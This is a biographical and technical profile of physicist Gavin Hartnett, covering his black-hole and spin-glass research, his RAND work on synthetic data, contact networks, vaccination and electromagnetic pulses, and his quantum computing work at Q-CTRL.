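# Gavin Hartnett: from theoretical physics to AI research at RAND

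## Education, posts and dates

Gavin S. Hartnett is a physicist and machine-learning researcher. He earned a doctorate in physics with a thesis on black holes. From 2017 to about 2022 he worked at the RAND Corporation, a US nonprofit that researches public policy, and he then joined Q-CTRL, an Australian quantum technology company. At RAND he studied how AI systems fail, particularly how an attacker can alter an image so that a trained model gives the wrong output. He also worked there on computer-generated data, social networks and the effects of nuclear weapons.

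Most of the exact dates in Hartnett's career come from *Gavin Hartnett*, his entry in The Org, an online directory of company staff. University records, RAND's pages and his own papers confirm several of the entry's details, but not all of them.

### From Syracuse to Southampton

Hartnett studied physics and mathematics at Syracuse University from 2005 to 2009. In April 2008, during his third year, Syracuse University (2008) announced that he had won a Goldwater Scholarship, a national award for undergraduates in science, mathematics and engineering. That year 321 of 1,035 nominees received one. He had already worked on theoretical cosmology with Mark Trodden and on condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, with Mark Bowick and M. Cristina Marchetti. He also helped Peter Saulson analyse data from LIGO, the American observatories that search for gravitational waves. He ran the data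 through audio mixing software and listened for patterns or irregularities that other forms of analysis had missed.

Hartnett moved to the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2009 and received his PhD there in 2015. His 376-page thesis, *Aspects of Black Holes in Higher Dimensions* (2015), covers the stability of higher-dimensional black holes and related problems in string theory. The university's catalogue lists Gary T. Horowitz as supervisor. According to The Org, Hartnett was a teaching assistant for all six years and head teaching assistant for two of them, starting in August 2010.

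From September 2015 to July 2017 he held a postdoctoral fellowship at the University of Southampton in England, where he continued to work on gravity and taught an undergraduate mathematics course each year. According to his website, he was based at the STAG Research Centre there. The dates for this part of his life are consistent. A junior in April 2008 would normally graduate in 2009, and his thesis is from the same year that he left Santa Barbara according to the directory The Org. Only the months at Southampton come from The Org alone.

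### RAND, 2017 to 2022

RAND began as an outside research body for the US Air Force. The econometrician Joel L. Horowitz (not Hartnett's supervisor), who took a job at the Army's equivalent after his own physics PhD, explains in *The ET Interview* (2024) why the military used such bodies. After the Second World War, it could not recruit the best people as civil servants or officers because the salaries were too low and the restrictions too many, but a separate organisation could hire them. RAND's work now extends well beyond the Air Force. The National Institute of Corrections' *RAND (Santa Monica CA)*, an entry on a US government website, describes it as a nonprofit that tries to improve policy through research, and warns that RAND's publications do not necessarily reflect its research sponsors' views.

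A sponsor is the body that pays for a study, often a government agency. Some of RAND's work is for the military. The RAND staff page *Sarah Harting* describes teams of scientists, engineers, operations researchers and policy analysts who work on problems for the US Department of War. Civilian agencies also pay for research. A National Institutes of Health grant to RAND funded *State policy heterogeneity analyses (2026)*, a statistical paper, under a named principal investigator, the researcher responsible for a project. According to the paper, the agency had no role in the design, analysis or writing. Such a declaration covers how researchers carry out a study but not the choice of subject, and the sponsor is bound to have some influence on that choice. Other sponsors may set different terms.

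Hartnett gives his RAND title as "information scientist". People from different disciplines hold this title at RAND. RAND's *Prateek Puri* describes an information scientist who studies whether large language models could speed the spread of misinformation, and who has also built fast models that stand in for physics calculations in forecasting natural phenomena. Two of Hartnett's collaborators who are now senior information scientists trained in chemical engineering and applied economics. Holders of the title all apply computing and data analysis, but to very different policy problems.

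Hartnett writes that he spent five years at RAND as an information scientist. The Org lists him there as an associate physical scientist from August 2017 to July 2019. He clearly stayed after July 2019, which is almost certainly when he changed title. The Org's entry refers to multiple roles at RAND but dates only the first, and in 2020 he was the first-named author of a RAND report and jointly led a RAND project. He joined Q-CTRL in June 2022, four years and ten months after starting at RAND, which is consistent with his figure of five years.

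On that reading, he was an information scientist for roughly the last three years, and his website applies this later title to the whole period. I could not confirm when his title changed or which month he left. A report with his name on it appeared in 2022, the year he moved, but his publications can't show which month he left because a report can come out after an author has gone.

Hartnett describes his RAND work as AI safety, computer models of nuclear weapons effects, and neural networks for problems about networks. The Org also lists blockchain, cryptography and quantum computing, so his interest in quantum computing seems to predate Q-CTRL. On the *Recent Projects* page of the same website, Hartnett also mentions red-teaming with OpenAI and Meta, or trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output so that its makers can fix it.

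On that page he credits himself with "founding RAND's influential AI research community". He does not say when he founded it, who belonged to it or what it did, and his own statement is the only evidence for the claim. RAND credits one of his colleagues, Li Ang Zhang, with developing RANDChat and AskRAND, its first research applications that use large language models, but that credit is for software and neither supports nor contradicts Hartnett's claim about a research community.

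### Collaborators at RAND

Zhang is the colleague whose work most clearly overlaps with Hartnett's. He holds a PhD in chemical engineering from the University of Pittsburgh, and before RAND he built decision-support models for treating sepsis. RAND's *Li Ang Zhang* lists two reports that he and Hartnett co-wrote. Hartnett is named first on the 2020 report, which covers artificial training data for systems that recognise military targets. Zhang is named first on the 2022 report, which examines whether attacks that fool AI systems would be feasible in real operations.

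Andrew Lohn, Jair Aguirre and Caolionn O'Connell all helped write the 2022 report. Lohn has a PhD in electrical engineering and came to RAND from materials science and nanotechnology. According to *Andrew Lohn*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, he led research at RAND mainly on cybersecurity and AI. He is now a senior fellow at CSET and has served on the staff of the US National Security Council. He and Hartnett also wrote a June 2022 paper on adversarial patches, printable images that can make a model miss or misidentify objects seen from above. Aguirre, according to RAND's *Jair Aguirre*, works on cybersecurity and AI, has a master's degree in applied economics, and earlier developed ways to analyse large amounts of computer-network data.

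Lance Menthe was second author of the 2020 report on target recognition. He later led a RAND study of the limits of AI for soldiers, published in 2024, whose authors included Zhang and Edward Geist. Geist's work with Hartnett was more theoretical. With Edward Parker, they studied the mathematics that neural networks share with spin glasses, which are physical models of many two-state units whose conflicting interactions cannot all be satisfied at once.

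*Deep Generative Modeling in Network Science with Applications to Public Policy Research* (Hartnett, Vardavas and colleagues, 2020) sets out each team member's part in a RAND project on computer-generated social networks. Hartnett and Raffaele Vardavas designed and managed the project as joint principal investigators. Hartnett also led the technical analysis with Michael Chaykowsky, including the development of the algorithm. C. Ben Gibson ran a separate set of statistical network models, Federico Girosi and Osonde Osoba advised on deep learning, and David Kennedy advised on the science of social networks. Lawrence Baker interviewed RAND researchers to find out where in the organisation the method might be useful.

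### Q-CTRL, from 2022

According to The Org, Hartnett joined Q-CTRL as a senior scientist in June 2022 and became lead scientist in January 2024. The company sells control technology for quantum devices and was the first spin-off from the University of Sydney's Quantum Science group, according to the university's *Q-CTRL*. Hartnett writes that he leads its Applications and Algorithms team, which looks for practical uses for near-term quantum computers. The Org shows nobody reporting to him, but he says his job includes managing a team, and a third-party chart can easily be incomplete. He seems to have still been in the post at the start of 2026. *Integrated error-suppressed pipeline for quantum optimization of nontrivial binary combinatorial optimization problems* (Sachdeva, Hartnett and colleagues, 2024) lists Q-CTRL as every author's affiliation, and its revised version includes measurements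 from January 2026. Any later move is unconfirmed.

On his website, Hartnett makes two large claims for this research. One is the largest demonstration of a Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger (GHZ) state with genuine entanglement across all its parts, at 75 qubits. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit, and a GHZ state links many qubits so that a measurement finds them all in agreement. An error in any one qubit can spoil the state. In *Achieving computational gains with quantum error-correction primitives* (2024), Liao, Hartnett and colleagues used up to nine extra qubits to detect errors and discarded the runs in which they found one, up to 78% of the total. They called the result the largest reported to date, so the paper supports the claim as of November 2024. Hartnett gives no date for the claim, and records of this sort do not last. The journal *PRX Quantum* published the work in 2025,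 according to the references in *Compressed Sensing for Efficient Fidelity Estimation of GHZ States* (2026).

The other claim is that his team gave the first demonstrations of gate-model quantum computers outperforming quantum annealers at optimisation. A gate-model machine applies a programmed sequence of operations to its qubits. An annealer, the kind of machine D-Wave sells, is more specialised and settles towards a low-energy state that encodes a good answer. Sachdeva and colleagues ran an adjustable circuit on IBM gate-model machines, used a conventional program to retune it after each batch of results, and occasionally shifted the starting state towards the best answer so far. A final conventional step flipped single bits wherever that improved the answer. They compared their results with published D-Wave figures for three spin-glass problems. The annealer had missed the best answer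 to one problem and had found it for each of the other two only once in 1,328,000 samples. Q-CTRL's method found those two answers in about 0.013% and 12% of samples.

D-Wave researchers McGeoch, Chern and colleagues (2024) replied the same month in *A comment on comparing optimization on D-Wave and IBM quantum processors*. They pointed out that the annealer figures came from an exploratory sweep through many settings, most of them obviously poor. The three problems were the annealer's worst out of ten, only Q-CTRL's answers had gone through the bit-flipping step, and the comparison left out running time. When they ran the annealer again with ordinary settings and the same bit-flipping, it had the higher success rate on ten of twelve problems and the shorter estimated time to a solution on all twelve.

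In their revised paper, Sachdeva and colleagues took the two exceptions as confirmation of their result. They also objected that D-Wave's figure for Q-CTRL's time per sample was wrong by a factor of about 100, in the annealer's favour. The objection is partly fair, because D-Wave had divided the time for Q-CTRL's whole tuning process by the number of samples from the final circuit alone, so the figure depends heavily on how many final samples are taken. But the tuning does take time, and a user has to repeat it for every new problem. The two exceptions are also weaker evidence than the reply suggests. When McGeoch and colleagues encoded the same spin-glass problems more efficiently, the annealer's success rates on those two rose to 24% and 57%, compared with 12% and 20% for Q-CTRL.

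Everyone who signed the paper worked for Q-CTRL and everyone who signed the comment worked for D-Wave, so both groups had a product to defend. The paper's original title said that an IBM machine "can outperform quantum annealers", but the current title doesn't mention annealers. Sachdeva and colleagues now claim to beat published annealer results, but accept that a different annealer set-up might do better. They claim no advantage over CPLEX, a conventional program that solved all the test problems exactly. Hartnett's website still has the broader claim, without these qualifications.

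## Theoretical work on black holes, spin glasses and neural networks

Before he worked on AI, Hartnett studied gravity, mostly black holes in spacetimes with more than the familiar four dimensions (three of space and one of time). String theory requires extra dimensions, which is one reason physicists study what black holes would be like in them. Theorists say a black hole exists if Einstein's equations have a solution that describes it. It is stable if small disturbances die away, and unstable if they grow until the black hole turns into something else.

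Some kinds of black hole can exist only in spacetimes with more than four dimensions. There, the horizon, the surface from which nothing can return, can be a ring as well as a sphere, and several different black holes can have the same mass and spin. In six or more dimensions, some rotating black holes have no maximum spin. The faster they spin, the flatter they get, until they resemble a black brane, a black hole that extends without end in one or more directions. Black branes are unstable, so Roberto Emparan and Robert Myers conjectured in 2003 that these black holes are also unstable when they spin very fast. Other physicists had confirmed this by 2010, but they knew little about how the black holes vibrate. In *Quasinormal modes of asymptotically flat rotating black holes*, Dias, Hartnett and Santos (2014) calculated these vibrations for two representative families.

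### Quasinormal modes and stability

When something disturbs a black hole, it vibrates, and the vibration normally fades as energy falls through the horizon or escapes as gravitational waves. A quasinormal mode is a single vibration of this kind, a damped oscillation that varies with time t as exp(−iωt). The frequency ω is a complex number, p + iq, so the expression splits into two factors:

exp(−iωt) = exp(−ipt) × exp(qt)

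The first factor oscillates without changing in size. The second grows or shrinks, depending on the sign of q, the imaginary part of ω.

For a non-rotating black hole in five dimensions, the slowest-fading mode that Dias and colleagues list has ω = 0.948 − 0.256i, where the unit of time is how long light takes to travel one horizon radius. After ten units, the vibration has shrunk by a factor of exp(−2.56), to about 8% of its original size. If the imaginary part of ω were +0.256 instead, the vibration would grow to about 13 times its original size after ten units and 167 times after twenty. One growing mode is enough to make a black hole unstable, because almost any disturbance contains some of it.

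To find the modes, they treated the disturbance as tiny and kept only the terms in Einstein's equations that are proportional to it. For a black hole that spins in one plane, this gave ten linked equations for ten unknown functions. They required waves to enter the horizon but never leave it, and to travel only outwards far from the black hole. Only certain values of ω meet both conditions, and they searched for these by computer.

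In six dimensions, a mode that stretches the round horizon into a bar starts to grow when the spin parameter reaches 0.740 times the "mass radius", a length that depends only on the black hole's mass. In seven dimensions the threshold is 0.730. Just past the threshold, the growth rate is about 0.521 times the excess spin. A black hole 0.01 over the threshold would therefore have a growth rate of about 0.005, and the bar would double in size roughly every 133 units of time, where one unit is the time light takes to travel one mass radius. Masaru Shibata and Hirotaka Yoshino had found matching thresholds and the same linear growth in 2010 by simulating the full equations, without assuming a tiny disturbance. This part of the result is solid because two very different methods agree on it.

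In five dimensions the methods give different results. The simulated black holes became unstable once the spin parameter passed 1.76 horizon radii. Dias and colleagues followed the suspect mode up to 4 horizon radii, and the imaginary part of its frequency approached zero but stayed negative. They concluded that these black holes are stable against tiny disturbances, and that the instability in the simulations must require a larger one. This is plausible, because a vibration that fades so slowly gives the neglected terms a long time to act. But they did not test this by simulating a larger disturbance, and their search left out modes that are symmetric about the rotation axis.

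They also studied non-rotating black holes in up to 100 dimensions. Many modes fade faster as the number of dimensions rises, but some settle near a fixed frequency, such as 1.01 − 1.00i. In nine or more dimensions, when they reduced the spin of a black hole that spins equally in every plane to zero, its main bar mode became one of these settled modes. These black holes have a maximum spin. A fast-fading mode is unlikely to be the one that becomes unstable, because it would have to change a great deal before the black hole reached that limit.

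### What the no black hole theorem rules out

In *A No Black Hole Theorem* (2014), Hartnett, Horowitz and Maeda proved that certain black holes can't remain unchanged inside a flux tube, a bundle of electric field lines held together by its own gravity. The simplest case is a black string in five dimensions, an ordinary black hole stretched along a line. One might have expected such a string to fit inside an electric flux tube, because physicists already had an exact solution for a black hole inside a magnetic one in four dimensions.

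The theorem assumes Einstein's theory of gravity, a flux tube with no singularities, and an electric field that points along the tube and doesn't vary along its length or over time. The string must also be uniform and sit at the centre. Versions of the theorem cover black branes that extend in more directions and the flux-branes of string theory, which generalise flux tubes in the same way.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the black string is stationary. The field equations then require the field along it to have the same strength at every distance, right up to the horizon. If the field is also smooth at the horizon, energy must flow inwards, because the rate of flow is a sum of squares with at least one positive term. But the Raychaudhuri equation, which describes how a bundle of light rays spreads or converges, allows a horizon to keep its size only if no energy crosses it. The horizon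 therefore grows, which contradicts the assumption that the string is stationary. Hartnett and colleagues credit Juan Maldacena with a simpler picture, in which the horizon behaves like a conductor with some resistance. The field drives a current along the string, and the heat from the current makes the black hole grow.

They extended the proof to strings of uneven thickness, provided the string runs around a dimension that closes on itself. For an uneven string of infinite length, they have numerical evidence but no proof. In their approximation, the string gets thinner along its length and pinches off at a finite distance.

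The title is broader than the result. Spherical black holes, which don't extend along the tube, can probably remain static inside it, and exact solutions of this kind exist for magnetic tubes. The theorem also doesn't apply to the flat-horizoned black hole that physicists often use in the gauge/gravity correspondence, because the field there has a component pointing away from the horizon.

### The gauge/gravity correspondence

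Under the correspondence, which Maldacena proposed in 1997, certain quantum theories of particles, without gravity, are equivalent to theories of gravity in a spacetime with more dimensions. That spacetime is usually anti-de Sitter (AdS) space, which is curved so that light can reach its outer boundary and return in a finite time. The particle theory describes what happens on the boundary.

The correspondence is useful because strongly interacting particles are hard to study. Physicists usually start with particles that don't interact and add the interactions as a series of small corrections. This method fails when the interactions are strong, because the corrections are no longer small. In the right conditions, though, the equivalent spacetime is only gently curved, and Einstein's ordinary equations describe it well. A theorist can therefore learn about a hot fluid of strongly interacting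 particles by studying a black hole at the same temperature. The black hole's quasinormal modes give the rate at which the fluid settles after a disturbance. The correspondence has passed many checks but has no general proof, and the particle theories it handles best only resemble the real theory of quarks.

Theorists can also vary the boundary. *Deforming black holes in AdS* (2018), a paper by other physicists, describes how changing the boundary's geometry typically deforms the horizon inside.

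MaRDI, a German database of mathematical research, lists two papers by Hartnett with "holographic", a term that refers to the correspondence, in their titles. The first, from 2016, is about rotating black holes in AdS space. The second, from 2019, is about a hot plasma of quarks and gluons, the particles that bind quarks together. By then he had been at RAND for two years. He also published on string theory and related subjects in 2018 and 2021, so the move away from gravity in his publications was gradual.

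### Spin glasses and neural networks

Hartnett had already started working on machine learning at Southampton, where he did part of the research for *Replica Symmetry Breaking in Bipartite Spin Glasses and Neural Networks* (2018), which he wrote with Edward Parker and Edward Geist. Two of his later RAND collaborators, Lohn and Osoba, commented on the manuscript.

Each unit, or spin, in a spin glass has the value +1 or −1. In the standard model, by David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick, every pair of spins interacts, and the total energy is

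H = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs and each coupling Jᵢⱼ is a random number. A positive coupling lowers the energy when two spins agree, and a negative one lowers it when they differ.

Three spins might have a coupling of +1 between the first and second, +1 between the second and third, and −1 between the first and third. The first two couplings favour three equal spins, but the last favours a difference between the first and third. Satisfying all three couplings would give an energy of −3, but no arrangement does so. The lowest possible energy is −1, which six of the eight arrangements reach. With thousands of spins, conflicts like this produce a huge number of low-energy states separated by high barriers.

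Hartnett and colleagues divided the spins into a visible group v and a hidden group h, and allowed interactions only between the groups:

H = −Σ Wᵢⱼ vᵢ hⱼ − Σ bᵢ vᵢ − Σ cⱼ hⱼ

The numbers b and c bias individual spins. Triangles can't occur in this arrangement, so a conflict needs a loop of at least four spins. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to generate examples like its training data, has the same energy function. Training determines the network's weights W, whereas in the spin-glass model they are random.

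To find the typical behaviour of a spin glass, physicists need to average ln Z over the random couplings, where Z is a sum over every arrangement of the spins. This is extremely hard to do directly. Averaging Zⁿ for a whole number n is easier because it amounts to studying n copies, or replicas, of the system with identical couplings. In the replica method, physicists calculate this average and then extend the formula to n = 0, where its slope gives the average of ln Z.

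The calculation needs an assumption about how alike the replicas are. Their overlap is the fraction of spins that agree minus the fraction that differ, so two replicas that agree on 80 spins out of 100 have an overlap of 0.6. The simplest assumption, replica symmetry, is that every pair has the same overlap. This assumption fails at low temperatures because replicas can settle into different low-energy states. For two groups of equal size, it also gives a negative entropy of about −0.16 per spin, which is impossible because entropy here is the logarithm of a number of arrangements.

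In 1980 Giorgio Parisi replaced the single overlap with a hierarchy, in which replicas are very similar within small groups and less similar within larger ones. This scheme, called replica symmetry breaking, implies that the low-energy states form a family tree and that, of the three distances between any three states, the two longest are equal.

Hartnett and colleagues assumed that Parisi's hierarchy also applies to a spin glass with two groups. They derived the model's energy with one level of the hierarchy and tested the result numerically. For groups of equal size, physicists already knew the lowest energy per spin, −0.7633. Replica symmetry gave a value 4.5% too low, and one level of the hierarchy reduced the error to 0.95%. Random sampling of a 400-spin system gave a value 1.9% too high. Hartnett and colleagues also showed that the same energy determines the answer to the optimisation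 problem of dividing a network into halves with as few links as possible between them. Solving random examples of that problem gave an error of 2.6%. These results support the assumption well but do not prove it.

They then trained a restricted Boltzmann machine with 784 visible and 500 hidden units on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured the distances between images three at a time. Triples of real images formed nearly equilateral triangles, as purely random spins would. Among images from the trained network, roughly 40% of the triangles had two equal sides and a shorter third one, compared with the 75% that Parisi's theory predicts for the random model. The network developed some hierarchy that its training data lacked, but the theory doesn't explain how much, because trained weights aren't independent random numbers.

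Hartnett and colleagues suggested that an unusual degree of hierarchy might help distinguish generated from real data. They did not build a detector, and they expected a large enough network to lose the extra hierarchy and match its training data. Later work on other kinds of network, including *Replica symmetry breaking in dense neural networks* (2021), cites their paper.

### Generating spin-glass states with normalizing flows

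Hartnett also used neural networks to study spin glasses. In *Self-Supervised Learning of Generative Spin-Glasses with Normalizing Flows* (2020), Hartnett and Masoud Mohseni of Google Research trained networks to generate states of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model.

A normalizing flow starts with simple random noise, one number for each spin, and passes it through a series of reversible layers that stretch and shift the numbers. Because the layers are reversible, the flow also gives the exact probability density of each output. If a flow doubles a number, for example, it spreads the same probability over twice the range, so the density halves. Training adjusts the layers until the outputs follow the desired distribution.

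A flow produces continuous numbers, but spins can only be +1 or −1. Hartnett and Mohseni's other paper, *A Probability Density Theory for Spin-Glass Systems* (2020), addresses this by pairing each arrangement of spins with a distribution of continuous values around it. To convert back, they calculate a weighted sum u of the continuous values for each spin and set the spin to +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2u/T)), where T is the temperature.

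As the temperature falls, the energy landscape of the converted, continuous values stops being a simple bowl at four times the temperature where the spin-glass phase begins. The flow therefore has to model a complicated landscape well before the spin glass itself becomes complicated, so it wasn't obvious that training would work.

Hartnett and Mohseni trained flows in two ways. In one, the flow generated its own samples and they compared its probabilities with the known energy formula, so they needed no data set. A flow trained this way can ignore some low-energy states with little penalty. In the other, they first produced samples by conventional random simulation and trained the flow to give those samples a high probability. This penalises a flow for missing states, but it depends on the slow simulation that a generative model might otherwise replace.

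Hartnett and Mohseni report that the trained flows reproduced the separate peaks of the spin-glass distribution and the relationships among its low-energy states. They also treated the output of each layer as a physical system with its own energy function. These systems range from plain noise at the first layer to an approximate spin glass at the last, and they found signs of a transition to the spin-glass phase partway through. The spin-glass model was a sensible first test because physicists already know its properties well, but success with it doesn't establish that flows can handle the less understood spin glasses behind practical optimisation problems. Hartnett and Mohseni left those for later.

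### Which methods carried over

Hartnett carried some of his working methods over from gravity to machine learning. He simplified problems by assuming a very large number of dimensions for black holes and a very large number of spins for spin glasses. He also checked results by calculating them in unrelated ways.

The spin-glass calculations use replicas and random sampling from statistical physics, and none of the specific tools of black-hole physics, such as Einstein's equations, horizons and the gauge/gravity correspondence. The method of small corrections, central to the work on quasinormal modes, helped Hartnett, Parker and Geist only near the temperature at which the spin-glass phase begins. Hartnett and Mohseni explain that disorder is the main feature of a spin glass rather than a small change to an orderly system. For trained networks, Hartnett could still use the physicists' measurements,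 such as the distances between three states, but not their replica formulas.

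## Simulation and generated data in policy research

In several RAND projects, Hartnett and his colleagues used artificial data or computer models because real data were scarce on the subjects they studied, such as military vehicles and the contacts between people in a city. A simulation can show only what follows from its assumptions, so the value of these studies depends on how well the assumptions match reality.

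### Training on video-game images

An automated target recognition system identifies military objects in images, often taken from a drone or satellite. It usually relies on an object detector, a model that draws a box around each object it finds and labels it. To train a detector, people collect images and mark the correct boxes and labels by hand. Images of military vehicles are hard to collect because some vehicles are secret and few can be photographed from every angle and in all weather.

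In RAND's *Operationally Relevant Artificial Training for Machine Learning* (2020), Hartnett and his co-authors asked whether training on realistic artificial images could avoid this problem. Most of their images were frames from ARMA 3, a military video game. A game can show a vehicle from any angle and in any light. Because the software has the vehicle's position, it can in principle label the frames automatically.

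To test detectors on real images, the team rented a Humvee, a US military utility vehicle, and filmed it by drone in the California desert. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues describe these images in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), where they reused them in an experiment on adversarial patches. The training set contained 4000 × 3000 pixel photographs, and the test set contained 1920 × 1080 pixel video frames. "Humvee" was the only category. A good score on these frames would show that a detector can find a Humvee in this desert, but not that it can find one in a snowy town or tell it apart from a similar vehicle.

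RAND's catalogue description of the 2020 study includes its aim but no accuracy figures, so it isn't enough to judge how well the game images worked. When the team needed a detector for another desert site in 2022, they trained it further on the real Humvee photographs rather than the game images. This is only weak evidence against the game images, because the real photographs existed by then and closely resembled the new footage.

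A detector trained on rendered images can fail on real ones because the two differ in ways that people barely notice. A game draws dust, glare and shadows by simplified rules, while a real camera adds noise and blur. If every rendered vehicle has unusually sharp edges, the detector may learn to rely on those edges instead of the vehicle's shape, and then miss vehicles in real photographs, where the edges are softer. Heslinga (2024), published by the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists photo-realism and variety among the challenges of simulated data. Realism doesn't guarantee variety, and a detector trained only on realistic images of a clean Humvee at noon would be poorly prepared to recognise a muddy one at dusk.

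Other developers have combined artificial images with real ones. One method trains the detector on many simulated images, then on fewer real photographs, which can correct errors it learned from the rendering. By the end of 2024, rendered images and pictures from AI image generators had each improved the detection of combat vehicles by roughly 10%. Berndt, a data scientist at the defence software company Systematic, had 420 real images with hand-drawn labels and rendered more in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Berndt reports that the artificial images helped only in some circumstances, an admission that is more credible because Systematic has an interest in the method's success.

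Data are still scarce. Vasankari (2026) argues in *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Turku, that data are the main constraint on military AI. Hartnett and his co-authors therefore picked an important problem, but the later work gives more support for using artificial images to supplement real ones than to replace them.

### Generating a city's contacts

A detailed model of an epidemic needs a contact network, in which each person is a node and each contact is a link. Researchers can rarely observe the whole network, because they would have to survey every resident, and privacy rules limit what they can collect and share. Surveys usually capture only parts of it. In RAND's FluPaths survey on influenza, 1,898 people each named up to 15 others whom they met regularly and said which of them knew one another. The answers describe each person's circle in detail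 but not how the circles connect.

In their 2020 report on social networks, Hartnett and colleagues trained a generative model on an existing network and tried to use it to produce entire networks. Researchers could share a generated network without exposing real people, or generate a smaller one when a simulation would run too slowly on the original.

This is difficult partly because there are so many possible networks. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair may or may not be linked, so there are 2 to the power N(N − 1)/2 possible networks, or about 35 trillion for ten people. There is also usually only one network to learn from. Here it was a network of Portland, Oregon, with about 1.6 million people and 20 million contacts in a typical day. A laboratory at Virginia Tech had produced it by simulating residents' daily movements, so Hartnett and colleagues were comparing one simulation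 with another.

They began by training a neural network to predict links. From a person's characteristics and contacts, it calculates a list of 64 numbers, z. In its basic form, the predicted probability of a link between persons i and j is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−zᵢ·zⱼ))

where zᵢ·zⱼ is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. A sum of 2 gives a probability of 88%, and a sum of −2 gives 12%. The predictor scored almost perfectly on links that the team had held back. But the pairs without a link in this test came from random sampling, and most random pairs in a city are easy to rule out.

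A second model then generated artificial residents with an age, gender, income and other characteristics. The team linked these residents at random, then ran a program that revised the links in many small rounds. In each round, the program either removed links with a low predicted probability or added links with a high one, then recalculated the lists. It kept the average near 12.3 links per resident, as in the Portland data. Without this limit, the network would have drifted towards having no links or linking everyone to everyone.

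The largest generated network had 100,000 people, with an average of 24.8 contacts each, compared with 24.3 in the original. This close match is weak evidence of realism because the team had fixed the number of links in advance. The shares of links within and between age groups, and between men and women, also matched well. But they matched almost as well in the random starting network, so this check could not show whether the method worked.

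The method had more trouble reproducing triangles, which are groups of three people who are all in contact with one another, as in a household or an office. The Portland network had about 130 million triangles, or about 81 per person, while the generated one had 8,589, or about 0.09 per person. A random network would have had about 2,500 in total, so the method improved on its starting point but remained far from its target. One likely reason is that the second model generated each resident independently rather than as a member of a family. The shortage of triangles matters for epidemics because infected people in a close group often meet others who already have the disease, which slows its spread to the rest of the city.

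An older statistical method, the exponential random graph model, also fell short. It gives each possible network a probability based on features such as the number of triangles. Because the calculation is too slow for a whole city, the team fitted the model to samples of 100 people and their contacts. It reproduced some of these samples well, but not the pattern of contacts in the full network. The fitting procedure failed on a sample of about 4,000 people.

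In another test, Hartnett and colleagues hid whether people had jobs and trained models to predict it. A model that used only a person's own characteristics was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for the better of two models that also used the person's contacts. The team thought the Virginia Tech simulation had probably assigned jobs without regard to contacts, which would have left no link between the two for the models to learn.

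### Whom to vaccinate first

In *Modeling the Impact of Social Distancing and Targeted Vaccination on the Spread*, Hartnett, Parker and colleagues (2021) studied COVID-19 vaccination using a network built from mobile-phone records rather than a generated one. They started with 2.2 billion location records from Portland and generally counted two people as in contact if their phones had stopped in the same ten-metre square at the same time.

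The records had many gaps, so the team combined about two weeks of stops into one typical day. They assumed that everyone spent 12 hours at home and that people with a regular daytime location spent eight hours there. They chose how many days to combine so that the average number of contacts matched estimates from the Virginia Tech laboratory. The phone records therefore helped determine which people had more contacts than others, but the average depended on the earlier simulation.

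The team made one network for the weeks before social distancing and another for the weeks after it began, and simulated an epidemic on each. A simulated person passes from susceptible to exposed, then infectious, then removed (recovered or dead). Longer contacts carry a higher risk of infection. Before each epidemic, the team vaccinated part of the population, either at random or starting with the people who had the most contacts.

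Vaccinating the best-connected 23% of people prevented an epidemic without distancing. With distancing, 6% was enough, whereas random vaccination still needed about 60%. The strategies differed because contacts were very unevenly spread. Before distancing, 65% of people had ten or fewer contacts, while about 0.4% had 140 or more. Random vaccination misses most of these highly connected people, who can infect many others, while the targeted strategy reaches them first.

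The advantage of targeting is large enough to be convincing, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The simulated vaccine works perfectly, everyone selected accepts it, and the planner knows how many contacts each person has. Those assumptions make the thresholds too low. The team had found in earlier work that targeting still did much better when the planner's information was imperfect, as long as the errors were not too large.

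Another choice probably biases the 23% figure in the opposite direction. The team set the infection rate so that cases grew from 50 to 500 in two weeks, as they had early in the pandemic, when there was little distancing. But they set it using the sparser network that represented contacts after distancing began, because when they used the denser one, the later epidemic often died out. The simulated disease was therefore probably too infectious for the network without distancing. The team also discarded runs with fewer than 1,000 cases, so their averages describe only outbreaks that took hold.

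The Portland study counted infections, not deaths, and its phone records contained no ages. Bubar and colleagues (2021) modelled vaccination by age and found that reducing deaths almost always meant starting with the people most at risk of dying, usually those over 60. The two findings are compatible because one concerns infections and the other deaths. Fewer infections would also protect older people indirectly, but the Portland study can't show whether this would save more lives than vaccinating them directly.

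Generated networks could one day support the same analysis in cities without phone records. The 2020 versions were not ready for this because they lacked triangles and had too few people with a small number of contacts. The second flaw matters because the case for targeting depends on how unevenly contacts are spread.

### Defence policy and electromagnetic pulses

Hartnett also lists natural-language processing, the analysis of text by computer, among his work on defence policy. The only source for this is his own brief description, in which he doesn't name a publication, the documents he analysed or any findings.

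His work on electromagnetic pulses is much better documented. *The Karzas-Latter-Seiler Model of a High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse* (Hartnett, 2024) presents free software for estimating the first phase of the pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. He knew of no other public code for such pulses. The paper lists RAND as his affiliation, although it appeared 20 months after he joined Q-CTRL, so he presumably did at least some of the work at RAND.

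The explosion releases gamma rays, which knock electrons out of air molecules. The model assumes that this happens between 20 and 50 km above the ground. The electrons move at close to the speed of light, and the Earth's magnetic field bends their paths, which makes them emit a pulse of radio waves. They also knock loose many slower electrons. These make the air conduct electricity, which weakens the pulse. For each of the two components of the electric field E, the model solves

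(2/cr) ∂(rE)/∂r = −μ₀J − μ₀σE

where r is the distance from the explosion, c is the speed of light and μ₀ is a physical constant. The current J of fast electrons builds up the field, and the conductivity σ of the air reduces it.

A more powerful explosion increases J and σ in the same proportion. Once the two terms nearly balance, E is close to −J/σ, so it depends little on the explosion's power. This explains Hartnett's finding that the peak field hardly grows once the explosion exceeds a few hundred kilotons.

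He also combined calculations for many points on the ground into a map of the pulse from a 5-kiloton explosion 100 km above Topeka, Kansas. The pulse is fairly weak directly below the explosion, weaker to the north, and strongest in a half-ring to the south, a pattern specialists call a "smile". It is weaker to the north because the Earth's magnetic field there slopes down in that direction, and electrons that travel along the magnetic field don't turn, so they add little to the pulse.

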